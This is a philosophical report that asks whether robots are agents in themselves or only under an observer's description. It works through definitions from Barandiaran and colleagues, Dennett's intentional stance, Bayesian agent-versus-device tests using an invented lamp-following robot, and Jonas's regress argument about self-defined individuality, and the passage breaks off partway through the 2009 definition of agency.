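# Are robots agents in their own right, or only under an observer's description?

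## The question and the terms it needs

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Engineers apply the word to vacuum cleaners, planetary rovers and programs that have no body. Philosophers have used it more narrowly, for something that acts rather than merely having things happen to it, and their standard example has long been a healthy adult human being with reasons for what she does. The difference in usage reflects a disagreement about whether a robot's being an agent is a fact about the robot or about the people who build it, watch it and find the word useful.

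In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) claimed that people usually call robots agents in only two senses. In the first, the robot's mechanical structure holds its material parts together so that they move as one body. In the second, the robot as a whole operates according to performance criteria that a designer or observer judges useful or coherent.

The claim comes from a discussion of what makes something a single system rather than a heap, and the examples around it explain the two senses. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" for the person who works there. No force draws them together, and without that person nothing separates them from the rest of the office. A clock's parts, by contrast, hold one another in place, much as gravity holds a planetary system together. But these physical connections don't determine what belongs to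 the clock as a clock. The bracket on the wall may grip the case as firmly as the case grips the mechanism, and the bracket is left out only because someone wants to know the time. On this account, robots are like clocks. Bolts hold their parts together, and someone's interest in what they do determines which parts make up the robot.

Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a particular environment, a description they hope nobody will dispute. This report's question concerns agents in that minimal sense, which involves neither consciousness nor reasoning. Their full definition also requires that the system sustain itself.

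### What engineers have meant by "agent"

The 1990s definitions that Barandiaran and colleagues collected are permissive, most of them because of a word or two. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, counted as an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or arms. The phrase "can be viewed as" doesn't specify who does the viewing or whether they have good grounds for it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every computer program is an agent under this definition if whatever supplies its input counts as its environment, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting. This need not have troubled Russell and Norvig, who openly left the verdict to the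 analyst by offering the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". Their 2020 edition defines AI as the study of agents, and Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that it never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents.

Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, required more of an agent. Her agent "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment", so the key terms are "tries" and "goals". She allowed several kinds of goal. These could be a state to reach, a reward to maximise, or an internal need to keep within a viable range. She also accepted goals that appear in an agent's behaviour but are not located in any one component. An observer has to identify such a goal, but it does not follow that the observer created it. In a later version, which Franklin and Graesser quote, Maes explicitly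 linked agents to a designer by referring to goals or tasks "for which they are designed".

Randall Beer's definition of an agent appears in two wordings. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, quote him as meaning "any embodied system designed to satisfy internal or external goals by its own actions" during long-term interaction with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues have "that pursues", in brackets, in place of "designed to satisfy". This removes the designer and makes the definition sound more like a claim about the system alone. Beer's mathematical framework also leaves open where the standard for success comes from. In Beer (1995), *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, an agent fits its environment when the two together satisfy "a given constraint" on how their states unfold over time. That constraint might come from an animal's need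 to stay alive or from an engineer's specification.

In 1995, Tim Smithers defined agents as systems that start and keep up an interaction with their environment "as an essential part of their normal functioning". The people who specify a robot ordinarily set the standard for its normal functioning.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. They let the agenda consist of goals "designed in by some other agent", so an agent need not have originated its "own" goals, and even a thermostat qualifies. A payroll program does not, because its output normally has no effect on its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. Under their definition, a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the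 dark, because it can no longer sense its environment.

These definitions support much of the 2009 claim. They all start with "a system" or "anything" that is already marked off from its surroundings, and none explains how to find one. Most also leave the goals to whoever wrote the specification. The word "only" is harder to defend, because whether a machine's output changes its later input is a matter of cause and effect, separate from whether the machine is in one piece or useful. Payroll programs are very useful, for example, and Franklin and Graesser still exclude them. So engineers had at least one further reason for calling robots agents. Barandiaran and colleagues have a reply, which is that a loop through sensors and motors is too weak a condition for agency, but it concerns what the word "agent" should require rather than how engineers use it.

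The roboticists Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano expected autonomous systems to survive in unfamiliar environments "by devising their own goals". Froese and colleagues, who quote them, advise treating talk of goals and agendas in this literature as loose metaphor.

### The lamp robot

An invented machine makes it easier to see what is in dispute. It has two wheels, each with its own motor, a light sensor on either side of its front, and a battery. The wiring crosses over, so that the left sensor drives the right motor and the right sensor drives the left. If *L* and *R* are the two sensor readings and *k* is a fixed number, then

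speed of right wheel = *k* × *L*
speed of left wheel = *k* × *R*

When the lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the robot swings left towards the lamp. A dock stands under the lamp, and when the robot rolls onto it, two metal contacts close and the battery charges. When the lamp is off and the room is dark, both readings fall to zero and the wheels stop.

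The designer wants the robot to stay near the lamp and scores it by the share of an hour that it spends within 30 centimetres of the lamp:

score = minutes within 30 cm ÷ 60

The designer uses film from an overhead camera to calculate a score of 0.75 for forty-five minutes. No part of the robot registers the score, and its wheels would have turned in the same way if the designer had lost the film.

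The lamp robot easily meets all the definitions above, at least while the lamp is on. It also closely fits the 2009 description, because a chassis holds it together and the designer uses a score to measure how well the whole robot works.

### Intrinsic and observer-relative features

This dispute depends on a distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew most fully in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A stone lying on a pile of letters would have its mass and chemical composition even if there had never been any people. It is a paperweight only because someone uses it or thinks of it as one. Searle calls features like mass intrinsic, and features like being a paperweight or being money observer-relative.

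Observer-relative features are real, and people can be wrong about them. A twenty-pound note is money because people treat it as money, and a visitor who denied that it was money would be mistaken. Engineers could therefore be right to call a robot an agent even if it is one only relative to an observer.

The lamp robot has both kinds of feature. It spent 45 minutes of the hour within 30 centimetres of the lamp, which is a fact about distances and times that holds whether or not anyone measures them. Whether the hour was a good one depends on what the designer wants. A second designer, who wants the robot to keep away from the lamp, could count the minutes it spent beyond that distance and score the same run 0.25, and no fact about the run would show which designer is right.

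A feature can also originate with people and be no less real. Wong discusses the view that machine agency is parasitic on human agency, and compares it with Searle's earlier suggestion that machines have only derivative intentionality, meaning that their states are about things only because people make or take them to be. Wong comments that a parasitic agent could still act. So a person may grant that everything the lamp robot does goes back to its designer and still ask whether the robot acts.

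### Three meanings of "functional"

People sometimes say that a robot is an agent "in a functional sense". The phrase is slippery, because "functional" has at least three meanings.

"Function" may refer to input-output behaviour, meaning which outputs follow which inputs. This is close to the mathematician's use of the word, and Russell and Norvig use it this way when they describe an agent as implementing a function from percept sequences to actions. If someone replaced the lamp robot's wires with a microchip that turned the same readings into the same wheel speeds, the robot would be functionally unchanged in this sense.

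"Functional" may instead refer to the role a part plays in a larger system. The left sensor's role is to help steer, and the heart's is to pump blood.

It may also mean usefulness to someone, as in the clock example, where Barandiaran and colleagues write of the function the clock serves for the observer, such as measuring time.

The three need not occur together. A lamp robot left running in an abandoned house keeps its input-output behaviour, and its sensors still help steer it, but it is no use to anybody. If someone then switches it off and wedges it under a door, it becomes useful again, though it has almost no behaviour.

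The 2009 passage on robots is a complaint about usefulness. A reader who takes "functional" to mean input-output behaviour will misread it as a complaint that behaviour is no evidence of agency. Elsewhere, the paper does claim that a verdict based on behaviour alone is less well supported than one based on a study of the mechanism, but that is a separate point and needs its own argument. The "functional sense of agency" covers any verdict based on what a system does or is good for, regardless of what holds the system together or where its goals come from.

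The real disagreement is about roles. Searle thought that physics contains only causes, and that observers assign even the heart its function because they already value survival. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an organism's own organization determines what counts as success or failure for some of its processes, with no observer needed. If Searle is right about hearts, organisms have no better claim than robots to roles that don't depend on an observer.

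### Parts that hold together, and systems that adjust to each other

Barandiaran and colleagues use "structural linkage" to describe the clock and "structural coupling" to describe how an agent deals with its environment, two terms that are also easy to confuse. Linkage joins the parts of one thing with hooks, bolts and glue. It needs no history, so a robot that left the factory a minute ago has all its linkages.

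Structural coupling is a term from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. It means a history of repeated interactions between a system and its environment, or between two systems, in which each triggers changes in the other until their structures fit. The system keeps its basic organization throughout. For example, a leather boot stretches and the foot wearing it grows calluses, so after some months the two suit each other without being permanently attached.

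Many roboticists use plain "coupling" for something weaker, namely mutual influence at each moment. Beer models the agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems, which means that the way each one changes depends on the state of both. With *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of the environment,

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)
d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

The lamp robot on its floor is coupled in this weaker sense. The light affects its wheels, its movement changes the light that falls on its sensors, and at the dock it draws current from the room. There is little structural coupling in Maturana and Varela's sense, because the number *k* is the same after a thousand trips as it was on the first. A robot that changed *k* with experience, in a room where its wheels gradually wore tracks, would come closer. Packing either robot in a crate with its battery removed would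 end the coupling but leave its parts fastened together.

### Three separate questions

The question of whether a robot is an agent combines several questions, and their answers can differ for the same system. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a person with a Parkinson's tremor is a distinct individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor is not an action because it is not guided by any of her goals or norms.

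The grip of the bolts is intrinsic, but it may not settle whether the robot is one thing or where it ends. While the robot charges, metal contacts join it to the dock, and a buyer who pays for both in one box may well count them as one product. If a robot has a boundary that does not depend on anyone's interests, something must determine where that boundary lies.

The question is whether a robot is the source of what it does. A robot that rolls down a sloping floor to a lamp may cover the same ground as one that drives there, so its path alone may not settle the question. Wong separates two problems. One is whether a particular piece of behaviour is an action, as when someone raises a hand in greeting, or merely happens, as when a magnetic pulse makes the hand rise. The other is whether the system can act at all, which has to be settled first for robots.

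Are the robot's goals its own? The score clearly belongs to the designer, who is often also the observer, as Pfeifer and Scheier (1999) note in *Understanding Intelligence*. The battery is a harder case, because an empty battery stops the wheels whether or not anyone is watching. Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask in *Enactive artificial intelligence* whether features of the world can matter to the system itself, or only to its designer or observer.

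Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, answers yes to all three questions for AI systems in general. Their hardware or software separates them from their surroundings, they use computational resources to act, and each pursues a goal because someone programmed it to. Barandiaran and colleagues would object to the last step, since they do not count a system as a model of agency if the only norms it satisfies come from outside.

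## Agency as a description that predicts behaviour

Someone could call the lamp robot an agent without first settling where it ends or whose goals it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. His claim about belief extends easily to agency in the minimal sense, because treating a thing this way begins with assuming that it is a rational agent.

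### Three ways to predict a robot

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which Dennett calls stances. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from what the thing is made of, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails if the clock breaks or, in Dennett's example, if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, and the observer then has to go back to physics.

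The intentional stance takes more steps. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Then she predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

All three ways of predicting behaviour work on the lamp robot. A physicist could calculate the current in each motor from the light falling on the sensors. A technician with the wiring diagram would expect the robot to turn towards whichever side is brighter. A visitor who knows only that it recharges under the lamp could say that it wants to charge and believes the dock is there, and predict that it will end up at the dock. Her prediction leaves out the robot's speed and exact path, but she can make it in about a second.

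For Dennett, any system whose behaviour people can "reliably and voluminously" predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. A lectern could pass for a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett ruled it out because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match, so they add nothing to the prediction. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can.

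A thermostat is harder to rule out. An observer who says that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer can predict when the boiler will come on. Dennett accepted this, but pointed out that little makes these "beliefs" about temperature in particular. The same mechanism, connected to a water tank, would regulate the water level. Similarly, if the lamp robot had heat sensors instead of light sensors, its crossed wires would steer it to a radiator. A machine with many ways of learning about and acting on its surroundings is harder to move to a different job, so its states are more definitely about one thing. Dennett thought the differences between thermostats, household robots and people were very large but only of degree, with no "magic moment" along the way.

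### What the Martians would miss

If the lectern fails to count as an agent only because people have an easier way to predict it, then agency may just reflect the observer's limits. Dennett addressed this worry with a story based on an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians arrive who can use physics to predict every human movement, and even Wall Street's closing figures days in advance. They no more need to think about human beliefs than an engineer needs to think about a thermostat's. Would people then be believers only from a human point of view?

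Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict how a stockbroker's finger will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other finger and voice movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way, and an observer who tracks only particles doesn't see what they have in common. He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen to a phone call. A Mrs Gardner asks someone who is bringing the boss home for dinner to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

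Dennett wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

Ten years later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offered a test for whether a pattern is real. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. But if the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, someone can describe it in fewer bits as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a short list of exceptions. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People may prefer an even shorter description that is slightly wrong, such as "bars, with 25 per cent noise".

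Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to one rule. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the next step perfectly, so the physical stance never fails there. But patterns on the grid can also form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that such a machine, including the equipment to copy itself, would take up about ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised the chess computer could predict its future by working out White's best move, which would take far less work than following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She might be wrong, because the chess program could be a poor one or some debris could drift in and break the machine.

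This test still leaves the observer some choice. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the long run, but they disagree in some cases, even about whether she will kill herself, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had found her real beliefs. The choice between their interpretations would then be "up to the observer", although the patterns they each found would be real.

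In Searle's terms, the fact that a short description predicts the lamp robot's path is intrinsic to the robot, but the choice between equally good descriptions depends on the observer. Dennett's view also puts robots and people on a single scale. He held that evolution had designed people to be rational, much as engineers design thermostats to be easy to understand, and he later developed the comparison with a thought experiment about a robot built to keep its owner alive. Having goals given by a designer would therefore not disqualify a robot from being an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that predicting a robot's path with a short description does not show whether success or failure matters to the robot.

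### Weighing agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and considers two kinds of hypothesis about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device hypothesis predicts what the system will do next directly from what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis specifies something for the system to maximise and predicts that it will take the best actions for that purpose, with some mistakes.

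Let *M*(agent) be the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and let *M*(device) be the same for the devices. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) ÷ (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

The average is weighted, so the hypotheses an observer favours at the start have more influence on it. Orseau and colleagues suggest that, ideally, a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to describe should have a weight of 2 to the power of −*n*, so that simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

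This accounts for several of Dennett's cases. A stone's supposed wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler way to predict its path. The thermostat is on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as short as the goal description, "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network in AlphaGo, a neural network that can choose good moves in the board game Go without searching ahead, is at the other extreme. It only reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

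Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter could move a triangle. Their device hypotheses predicted each move from only the kind of cell in front and the previous move. Their agent hypotheses had one of the four balloons as the triangle's goal. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the reported likelihoods favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. That balloon was hard to reach, and a system that merely reacted to the nearest cell would have been unlikely to get there.

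A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. An observer might have thought that it wanted to avoid walls, but the calculation included only the balloons as possible goals.

The list of hypotheses mattered even more when the triangle set off for one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to the green one instead. At first, Orseau and colleagues limited each agent hypothesis to a single goal, and the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. Once they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the same moves favoured the agent description by some 700 trillion to one.

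The method also has no option for "neither". For 100 random moves, it gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, although both descriptions fitted badly.

The two kinds of hypothesis are also hard to keep apart. If the devices include every possible computer program, then some of them are programs that plan how to reach a goal. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device, and this lengthens the description by no more than the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against these planning devices. But the agent hypotheses aren't penalised for their planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. We couldn't determine how heavy that penalty should be by observing the triangle.

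They openly accept most of this. They call their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective, and they say it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also assume that the observer has already identified the system and knows which events are its inputs and outputs.

### Ten turns towards the lamp

Suppose an observer watches the lamp robot make ten turns, all towards the lamp. One hypothesis is that the robot is trying to reach the lamp and turns the right way 95 per cent of the time. Another is that it turns left or right at random, with equal probability.

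goal: 0.95^10 ≈ 0.599
coin flip: 0.5^10 ≈ 0.000977
ratio: about 613 to 1

If these are the only two hypotheses and she starts with even odds, the probability that the robot is an agent is 613 ÷ 614, or 99.8 per cent.

A friend then suggests a different device, which turns towards whichever sensor receives more light but gets it wrong 5 per cent of the time. With only one lamp in the room, that sensor is always the one on the lamp's side. The likelihood is therefore 0.95^10 again, the same as for the goal hypothesis.

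The observer still has to divide her starting odds. If she keeps half for the goal and splits the other half equally between the two devices, the average for the devices is (0.599 + 0.001) ÷ 2 = 0.300, and

*P*(agent | behaviour) = 0.599 ÷ (0.599 + 0.300) ≈ 0.67

Adding one more hypothesis has lowered her confidence from near certainty to two chances in three, without any new observations of the robot. The remaining lead of 2 to 1 comes only from the probability she initially gave to the coin flip. Watching a thousand more turns in the same room wouldn't change that lead, because two hypotheses that always give the same predictions keep their starting odds.

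She needs to change the room in ways that would make the robot behave differently under the two hypotheses.

| Change to the room | If the robot is trying to reach the lamp | If it turns to the brighter sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A brighter torch on the opposite side | It turns towards the lamp | It turns towards the torch |
| A sheet of glass in front of the lamp, with a gap at one end | It goes round through the gap | It pushes against the glass |
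| The lamp goes out halfway | It carries on to where the lamp was, if it can remember | It stops |

With the torch on, a turn towards it has a probability of 0.05 under the goal hypothesis and 0.95 under the brighter-sensor hypothesis. Each such turn therefore favours the brighter-sensor hypothesis by 19 to 1, and three would favour it by 19^3, or 6,859 to 1. Given its wiring, the lamp robot would turn to the torch, push against the glass and stop in the dark.

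A defender of the goal could say that the robot wants to reach the lamp and has mistaken the torch for it. Dennett allowed observers to attribute false beliefs if they could explain how the beliefs arose, and here they could. The glass would be harder to explain, because an agent that kept bumping into it ought to try another way eventually. The defender might then reduce the robot's goal to facing the brightest light. Since the best way to achieve that is to turn towards the brighter sensor, no test could separate the two hypotheses. They are also about equally short, so the robot would be a borderline case like the thermostat, and attributing a goal to it would not help the observer predict its behaviour.

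### Looking inside

The observer could have avoided this work by opening the robot, where she would have found two crossed wires and nowhere to store the position of a lamp. Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, gave this kind of knowledge a central place. Rohde also co-wrote *Defining Agency* with two others, and the argument here supports that paper's claim about mechanism and behaviour.

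Rohde and Stewart noted that people can be wrong when they attribute autonomy on first impressions. Their example of such a judgement was the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a computer has to convince a person, through written messages, that it is human. The judge has only behaviour to go on. Rohde and Stewart proposed, against the spirit of both Turing's test and Dennett's stance, that observers then form a serious hypothesis about the generative mechanism, meaning whatever produces the appearances that led to the first judgement. They called the better-supported judgement a "fortified ascription".

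They did not claim that it was free of the observer. Maturana had written that "everything said is said by an observer", and he and Varela illustrated the point with a submarine pilot who has never been outside his vessel. He gets through a reef by reading meters and pulling levers. A person on the shore sees him avoid obstacles, but reefs and obstacles are her concepts, which he has never needed. A scientist who describes a mechanism likewise relies on distinctions she has chosen. Rohde and Stewart concluded that nobody can strictly separate ascribed from genuine autonomy, although the distinction remains useful.

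The ten turns are a good reason to agree with them that knowing the mechanism strengthens the judgement. Behaviour in one room fitted two hypotheses equally well. The wiring diagram shows immediately which is right, and lets the observer predict what would happen if someone added torches and glass to the room.

An engineer who understood a system's mechanism would still need to know what sort of mechanism makes something an agent. She could read every number in AlphaGo's policy network and still find that "it wants to win" was the best short description of what it does. Dennett would add that nothing she had learned made this pattern less real. He also granted that a system's internal make-up must meet severe constraints before anyone can use the intentional stance to predict its behaviour in varied circumstances. He can therefore agree with Rohde and Stewart that the mechanism is important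 evidence. Barandiaran and colleagues go further and hold that a system is an agent only if it has a particular kind of organization, however well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

### Meeting someone on a line

Rohde and Stewart illustrated their proposal with an experiment on how people recognise one another, which Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) later described in full in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms. Each uses a computer mouse to move an avatar, in effect a cursor, left and right along a line that they share but can't see. When an avatar meets something on the line, the person moving it feels a stimulus on their free hand. The stimulus is either on or off, so everything on the line feels the same at the moment of contact.

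Each participant can meet three things: an object that stays still, the other person's avatar, and a "shadow" that copies that avatar's every movement at a fixed distance. Participants have to click whenever they think they have met the other person. The shadow makes this difficult because it moves exactly as a person does. But participants feel contact only when the other person touches their avatar, not when the other person touches their shadow.

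About two-thirds of the clicks were correct, which suggests that people could tell the avatar from the shadow, but the number of contacts suggests they may not have been able to.

| | Share of clicks | Share of contacts | Clicks ÷ contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other person's avatar | 66% | 52% | 1.3 |
| Shadow | 23% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Fixed object | 11% | 33% | 0.3 |

For any given contact, participants were no more likely to click on the person than on the shadow, though they did distinguish both from the fixed object. Most of their clicks were on each other because most of their contacts were with each other. When two avatars touch, both people feel it and turn back to investigate, so they keep meeting. Someone who touches a shadow turns back alone, and the person it belongs to moves on.

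Lenay and Stewart (2012) argue in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* that research on how people recognise other minds has wrongly separated the observer from the scene, as if she had to watch a thing and then decide whether to take the intentional stance towards it. They ask whether two people look at each other because each has recognised the other, or recognise each other because their eyes have met. In their experiment, at least, recognition came mostly from the meeting.

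The result also shows a weakness in judging agency from a path alone. The avatar and its shadow follow the same path, a fixed distance apart, so an observer who knew only their paths would have to give each the same probability of being an agent. She could use the method of Orseau and colleagues to tell them apart only if she included contacts in the inputs.

However, the experiment doesn't show that whatever responds to touch is an agent. The participants knew they were looking for a person, and the experimenters knew which avatar was the person's because they had set up the line. A program that reversed direction after each contact might have kept a participant coming back in the same way and drawn many of the clicks.

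### When people ascribe agency, and when they are right

Why people greet a robot is a question about people. Whether they are right to treat it as an agent depends on what agency is and what the robot is like. The two questions are easy to confuse in the case of social robots, such as receptionists and companions, because people talk to them and thank them while knowing that they are machines.

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer tried to explain how people can treat a robot as an agent while knowing it is a machine. They compared a social robot to a hand puppet. A child talking to a rabbit puppet can see that it is made of cloth, but she takes it as a depiction of a rabbit and plays along. Similarly, they proposed, people see a robot's machinery, take it to depict a character and pretend to deal with that character. They also know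 that the robot's designers, makers or owners are responsible for it. If Clark and Fischer are right, a guest can thank a robot receptionist without believing that it is an agent.

In *The second-order problem of other minds*, a commentary on the proposal, Friedman and Tasimi (2023) suggested that people might instead see social robots as real social agents, with more limited capacities and fewer moral rights than humans. They also argued that robots are a particularly difficult test case for the idea of depiction. This may be because a robot, unlike a puppet with a hand inside it, moves with nobody visibly working it, and because the guest would say the same "thank you" whether she was pretending or thought the robot was a limited sort of agent.

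If Clark and Fischer are right, the guest makes no mistake when she thanks the robot, because she isn't claiming that it is an agent. The robot could still be an agent, just as an actor who depicts a king is also a person. If Friedman and Tasimi are right, she is claiming that the robot is an agent, and the claim could be false. Neither account covers engineers very well. The lamp robot has no face and plays no character, and the engineers who call it an agent are not pretending.

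If agency depends on how people deal with one another, there may be no gap between ascribing it and being right about it. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency is "a determination emerging from social interactions" rather than a property anyone can locate in an individual. On their view, it can change with the observer or with the social, technical and legal setting. They are writing about large neural networks, but their argument could also apply to the lamp robot. If the robot ran over a visitor's foot, the visitor might scold it while her insurer might treat it as equipment. On Timaite and Castelle's view, no further fact about the robot would show that one of them had misjudged it.

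Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies may want the public to regard AI models as agents, so that people blame an opaque network instead of the company. This warning makes sense only if the public could accept the idea and still be wrong about something. Timaite and Castelle could answer that people would be wrong about who should be accountable. That mistake is important, but a court could correct it by holding the manufacturer liable, without deciding whether the machine does anything by itself.

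Dennett used betting as a different safeguard against popular error. He observed that astrology has many followers who find patterns in events, but that people have made money only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. Whether a description predicts behaviour doesn't depend on how many people accept it. Everyone in the room could agree that the lamp robot wanted to reach its dock, but they would still lose a bet that it would find its way round the glass.

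## What makes a system one thing: conventional, mechanical and self-maintained boundaries

An observer who predicts what the lamp robot will do next has already decided what counts as the robot. She includes the wheels and leaves out the dock. Few people would dispute this boundary, but that doesn't show that it exists independently of observers. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an observer can in principle separate a system from its environment anywhere, so she needs a reason to prefer one separation to the others.

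### Three grounds for a boundary

Convenience is the weakest reason to treat several things as one system. The desk and its contents are a "workplace" only to the person who works there. If she starts keeping her papers on the windowsill, the windowsill becomes part of the workplace, though only her use of it has changed.

Physical cohesion doesn't depend on anybody's habits. The strong nuclear force bound protons and neutrons into atomic nuclei billions of years before there were physicists. But cohesion isn't enough to single out the clock on its bracket as the thing that matters, because forces also hold together each brass gear inside it, each atom in the gear, and each atom's nucleus.

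A living cell suggests a different reason to count something as one system. Its membrane keeps certain molecules close enough to react with one another, and some of these reactions produce new molecules for the membrane. If the membrane bursts, the contents drift apart, the reactions stop and the cell makes no more membrane. By this criterion, a process belongs to the cell if it helps to keep the cell's other processes going and they help to keep it going. The processes depend on one another in this way whether or not anyone observes them.

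### Owned and accorded identity

Barandiaran and colleagues support the third ground with an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, quoting his 1968 essay *Biological Foundations of Individuality*. Jonas asked what makes an organism the same individual over time, and he compared organisms with artifacts. Suppose the lamp robot's owners replace its wheels one year and its chassis the next. It remains the same robot if they keep treating it as the same, which they can do because they remember it. Jonas said that people "accord" this identity to the artifact. His argument, with the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues draw from it, goes as follows.

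1. An artifact is one lasting thing because someone accords it that identity.
2. Whoever does so must already be one lasting thing, with a memory.
3. Either someone else accords this person an identity, or the identity is the person's own.
4. If someone else accords it, the same question arises about them. A chain that always needs one more accorder never explains how anyone came to have an identity.
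5. So at least one accorder has an identity that nobody accorded.

Jonas thought that living things have identities of this kind, "owned by, not loaned to" them. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the same reasoning to boundaries. If every agent needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, then the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

The regress argument establishes only that at least one thing that accords identity to others must have an identity of its own. It doesn't follow that every agent must define its own identity, as Barandiaran and colleagues require. Jonas's comparison with loans shows why. If everyone in a town lived on money borrowed from a neighbour, there would be no money to borrow, so somebody must have money of their own. But a borrower can still buy bread. In the same way, a designer with an identity of her own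 might lend one to the lamp robot, and the robot might then act. There would be no regress, because the designer's own identity isn't borrowed.

The stronger conclusion requires another premise, that nothing does anything *by itself* if someone else decides where it ends. This premise has some plausibility. A robot drives itself across the floor if its designer counts the battery as part of it, but something else drives it if she counts the battery as a separate product strapped to it. The motion is the same, so only her choice of boundary determines whether the robot moved by itself. But people who think that all agency is relative to a description would accept this result, so the extra premise assumes part of what is in dispute. The regress is still a problem for anyone who says that a thing is an agent only because some other agent describes it as one, since that account can't explain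 the agents who do the describing.

A critic might also object that step 3 offers only two options, when the designer may be one thing simply because her body holds together, as a nucleus does. Jonas's answer, which *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) takes up, is that a nucleus lasts by keeping its particles, whereas an organism lasts by taking in matter and getting rid of it, so its form doesn't depend on any particular portion of matter. Its body holds together for years because the organism keeps rebuilding it.

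Alternatively, two people might give each other an identity, so that the chain becomes a circle. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent may need a community of other agents in order to develop. But each person would have to exist as an individual before she could give the other an identity, so the circle doesn't explain how either became an individual.

### The 2009 definition, clause by clause

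Under the individuality condition in *Defining Agency*, an agent must be a system that is "capable of defining its own identity as an individual" and thereby distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails this condition because the container sets its limits, while a kitten meets it because its body produces and repairs itself. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other requirements, because without an individual there is nothing to act or have goals.

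Their full definition describes the kind of organization that would satisfy all the requirements together. In slightly simpler words, a system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with an environment *E* if and only if:

- 1\. *S* is an open autonomous system, meaning that
  - 1.1. *S* is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the rest;
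  - 1.2. the environment of *S* consists of the outside processes that can affect *S* and that *S* affects;
  - 1.3. *S* needs certain conditions, which *S* itself specifies and which depend on *E*;
- 2\. *S* modulates *C* adaptively, meaning that
  - 2.1. *S* changes the constraints that determine how it and *E* influence each other;
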